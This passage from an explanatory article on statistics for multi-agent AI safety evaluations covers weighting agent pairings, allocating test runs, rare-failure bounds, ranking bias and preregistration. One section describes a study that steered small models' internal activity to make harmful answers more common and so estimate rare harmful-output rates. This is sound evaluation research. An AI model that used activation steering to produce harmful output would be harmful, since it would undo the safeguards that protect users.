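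With more models, an evaluator can look for the few weights that affect the conclusion. In the group game of Huynh and colleagues, for example, whether Claude ranked above Gemini depended on how common Qwen was relative to GPT. The evaluator can also check whether any break-even point exists by using linear programming to find the minimum and maximum difference between two options. If both have the same sign, no pattern of encounters consistent with the shares can reverse the conclusion.

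### How many runs each pairing needs

The ranges above treat the measured failure rates as exact. If runs are independent, the chance error in a weighted average has the variance:

variance = Σ w_ij² × r_ij × (1 − r_ij) / n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of runs in a cell, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. With 100 runs in every cell and random mixing, the score of 5.6 per cent for A, B and C has a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.0 to 7.3. By coincidence, this interval is nearly as wide as the range of 3.4 to 7.0 that comes from not knowing how the agents mix. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but not the range due to unknown mixing.

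Because the formula squares the weights, most of the error can come from one or two common pairings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best way to divide a fixed number of runs. To make a sum of terms a/n as small as possible, each n should be proportional to the square root of its a. In a pairing table, a is w_ij² × r_ij × (1 − r_ij), which gives:

n_ij in proportion to w_ij × √(r_ij × (1 − r_ij))

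This rule, known as Neyman allocation, goes back to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If two pairings have the same weight, one that fails 10 per cent of the time should get about three times as many runs as one that fails 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs to divide among ten pairings, each with a failure rate of 10 per cent. One pairing accounts for half of all encounters, and the other nine share the rest equally. The table compares three ways to divide the runs. The third column shows what happens if the evaluator was wrong about which pairing is most common and reweights the same results later.

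| Runs for the common pairing and for each other | Standard error | Standard error if another pairing is the common one |
|---|---|---|
| **100 and 100 (equal)** | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| **300 and 78 (compromise)** | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| **500 and 56 (by weight)** | 0.95 points | 2.1 points |

Allocating runs according to weight cuts the standard error from 1.6 to 0.95 points. Equal allocation would need almost 2,800 runs to match that. But if the weights are wrong, allocating by weight does worse than equal allocation. When encounter rates are uncertain, a sensible default is to give every pairing 50 runs and allocate the other 500 by weight. This compromise keeps most of the gain and loses less if the weights are wrong.

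The rule also requires the failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) learns them during the test by giving each new run to the pairing where it should most reduce the variance of the overall estimate. It draws each pairing's variance from values that fit the results so far, so a pairing with no early failures can still get more runs. If it used the observed variance, a pairing with no failures in its first ten runs would have an estimated variance of zero and would never get another run.

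Rough estimates of variability may be enough to decide how many tests to run on each agent pairing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided a knowledge test into groups of questions and used a small Qwen model to estimate how much a larger one's results would vary within each group. The mean squared error was 83.7 per cent of that from plain random sampling, close to the 82.8 per cent achieved with the true variances. Using the same number of questions from each group gave 90.9 per cent. For agent pairings, a pilot test or results from an earlier version of a model could provide the estimates.

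### Rare pairings and rare failures

Dividing runs by weight leaves little evidence about rare pairings. With equal failure rates, a pairing that makes up 2 per cent of encounters would get 20 of the 1,000 runs. If none of them failed, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 14 per cent:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

This uncertainty hardly affects the overall score, since 2 per cent of 14 is less than 0.3 points. But it matters a lot to the people whose agents meet in that pairing, and to anyone interested in the worst case. Bringing the limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

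For very rare failures, even a few thousand runs can be too few. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

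They then used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method could help estimate the probability of rare failures between agents, but the researchers tested single answers rather than conversations. It also requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for closed models.

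### Schedules that favour close contests

Evaluators who want a ranking often give more runs to pairs whose relative strength is unclear. The game-playing system of Plomecka and colleagues, for example, cuts back matches once the stronger model is clear. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6 per cent of their maximum number of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5 per cent.

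Pooling the results would therefore give close pairs far more weight than lopsided ones. With a maximum of 40 matches, a model would play an equally strong opponent about 38 times and a much weaker one about six times. If it won half of its matches with the equal opponent and 95 per cent with the weak one, its win rate would be 56 per cent with pooling and 72.5 per cent with equal weights. The pooled figure doesn't describe real use either, because how closely matched two models are has nothing to do with how often people use them together.

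Plomecka and colleagues correct for this with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength:

chance that i beats j = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all the results, so a model doesn't lose rating points just for facing strong opponents. The researchers also give each of the ten games the same total weight so games with many matches don't dominate, but pairs of models within a game still have unequal weights. When they refitted the ratings with equal weight for every pair, 22 of the 741 pairs changed order, and no model moved more than four places.

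The correction is incomplete because a single strength score cannot describe a model that is good at some games and bad at others. In a simulation, the researchers removed each model and added it again under a schedule that concentrated even more on closely matched opponents. The three highest-ranked models finished 61 to 71 points below their original ratings. The researchers acknowledge that a model's rating depends on its mix of close and lopsided matches.

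Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, explain that if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit perfectly, the pairs that evaluators sample most often have the most influence on the estimated strengths. Two sampling schedules can then produce different rankings from the same underlying preferences, however many results evaluators collect.

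The usual remedy is to weight each result by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) used this method to restore equal weight for every pair on a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, because the site showed similar models together more often. An evaluator who wanted to match real encounters could instead use w_ij divided by the probability of choosing the pair. Neither version works for a pair the schedule never chooses, and a pair it chooses very rarely makes the result noisy.

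Evaluators can calculate a failure rate for each agent pairing without modeling agent strength, then apply any weights. Testing some pairings more often than others therefore affects only how precise each rate is. A test schedule designed for ranking agents may still leave some rates too imprecise for a risk score.

### What others need to reweight the results

Above all, a report should include the full table, with the number of failures and runs in every cell. With percentages alone, readers can calculate a new average but not its standard error. The table should include self-pairings, because they can make up most real encounters, and should keep roles and speaking orders separate. It should also mark untested pairings as missing, so readers don't assume they are safe.

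The usage shares need a date, a source and a unit of measurement, and the failure rates need test dates and model versions.

A short list of results under stated assumptions can then accompany the table. For A, B and C it could look like this:

| Assumption | Risk score |
|---|---|
| **Shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, random mixing** | 5.6% |
| **Same shares, half of encounters reserved for copies of one model** | 4.8% |
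| **Same shares, agents meet only their own copies** | 3.9% |
| **Same shares, any mixing** | 3.4% to 7.0% |
| **Shares of A and C swapped, random mixing** | 10.8% |
| **Every cell counted equally** | 9.0% |
| **Worst cell** | 20% |

Shared formats for test results are not yet designed for pairings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common format and a public database covering more than 22,000 models. Each summary record describes a test of one model and has no main field for a partner or a role. An optional file can hold the details of every run, including whole conversations, so an evaluator could store the partner's name there. But software could not automatically combine pairing tables from different tests unless evaluators agreed on where to put the name.

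### Fixing the main result in advance

Critics can object that a list of seven scores lets everyone choose the one they like. A company selling Model A could quote 3.9 per cent, and a competitor could quote 20 per cent. The evaluator has the same freedom. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that extra test settings are so easy to run that researchers can try many and report the ones that give the result they want. Changing the weights is even easier, because it needs no new runs.

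Evaluators could choose the main weighting before seeing any failure rates and publish that choice in a plan. The plan would list the roster, the source and date of the usage shares, the assumption about mixing and the minimum number of runs for each pairing. The other scores would then show how much the main score depends on those choices.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how six models behave inside different software set-ups, using four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the main analysis in advance and planned to repeat it in 18 versions, with different choices of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers. A broader exploratory set had 384 versions. Gringras describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

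Gringras changed the registered plan after discovering that one set of questions did not test a safety property. He added a replacement set in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. An evaluator whose usage shares become outdated during a test could similarly publish one score using the planned shares and another using the new ones.

Registration cannot make a poor weighting accurate, and it offers little protection if the evaluator already knows which pairings are dangerous. A developer who has seen pilot results could register weights that give those pairings very little influence on the average. This would be harder if an outside body chose the source of the shares. Publishing the range for any mixing would also help, because a developer who accepts the usage shares cannot change the range's upper limit by choosing a convenient pattern of encounters.
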